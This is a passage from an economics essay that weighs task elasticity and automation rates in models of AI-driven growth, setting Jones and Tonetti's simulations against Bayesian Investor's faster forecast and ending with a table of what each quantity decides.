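That small remainder could require more people than the task model suggests. Suppose machines do 99% of every task and nothing can replace the human part. A given output then takes 1% of the original workforce, whatever the elasticity. If machines instead did 99% of tasks completely and people did the rest, the same output would take only 0.14% of the original workforce at σ = 0.3 (author's calculations). The first case needs more people because labour limits every task, so no task is abundant enough to make up for the others.

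But the study compares machines with workers whom firms can hire. Without workers, a machine-run economy would have to spend more on accuracy or accept more errors, and either might be feasible. So the study suggests that people will keep many jobs for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence about whether machines could do without them. It also covers only one type of AI, and cheaper computing would change the point at which firms stop automating.

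### The objection that automation will be faster

Bayesian Investor thinks even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is too slow. Its latest version has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while he expects at least 30%. He argues that about a decade ago AI systems went from each learning a single task to being able to apply what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of this change. He also cites METR's measurements, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and expects the trend to extend to physical work. He thinks robots' software can already learn about as well as people can, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

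He predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every task that growth requires. If this means that people would then be necessary for only 1% of tasks, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining human tasks each year between 2023 and 2030, 20 times the historical rate (author's calculation).

Jones and Tonetti chose their two speeds because they had data for both. They regard these speeds as extremes and think the real transition will probably be a mix of the two. Jones also notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

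Neither side's evidence settles the matter. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so results on them are weak evidence about physical work such as wiring a building. But general-purpose AI could spread faster than the computer industry's history suggests, because no earlier machine could learn a new job from examples of other jobs.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation rate should rise fourfold, from 1.7% to about 7% a year, if the computing power machines can apply to a task used to double every two years, in line with Moore's law, and now doubles every six months, as it has for the largest AI systems (author's calculation). This assumes that the remaining tasks are spread over levels of difficulty in the same way as earlier ones. The new rate would be higher than the computer industry's 4.2% but far below the 34% that Bayesian Investor's forecast implies.

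His forecast therefore depends on the remaining tasks being similarly difficult, so that a robot able to do one could soon do nearly all of them. Self-driving cars suggest that the last few tasks could take much longer, since the cars handled ordinary roads years before they could cope with unusual situations. Language models are better evidence for his view, because a single system learned to translate, write code and answer legal questions at about the same time. Nobody yet knows which pattern physical work will follow.

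### What each quantity decides

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to economists' belief in weak links. Bayesian Investor likewise says that the slow growth in Jones's model comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, although he thinks the automation rate matters more for the future.

Judging by Jones and Tonetti's index, the automation rate matters at least as much as σ in their simulations. At the historical automation rate, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 0.9 to 1.3. Keeping σ at 0.3 and raising the automation rate to the computer industry's level increases Φ from about 1 to 2 (author's calculations). The automation rate outweighs σ even more for the minimum workforce. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the wait by a little under half, whereas the automation rates that Jones and Tonetti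 and Bayesian Investor have in mind differ by a factor of up to 20.

The last task is a separate question, because a high automation rate does not guarantee that machines can finish the job.

| Quantity | Question it answers when σ is 1 or lower |
|---|---|
| Task elasticity (σ) | How few people could keep output going before automation is complete, and how much slow machines on the hardest tasks would hold back the rest |
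| Automation rate | How many years it takes to reach a given minimum workforce |
| Whether machines can do the last essential task | Whether output without people can ever rise above zero |
| How well machines do the last task when they first manage it | Whether output without people jumps or climbs from near zero |
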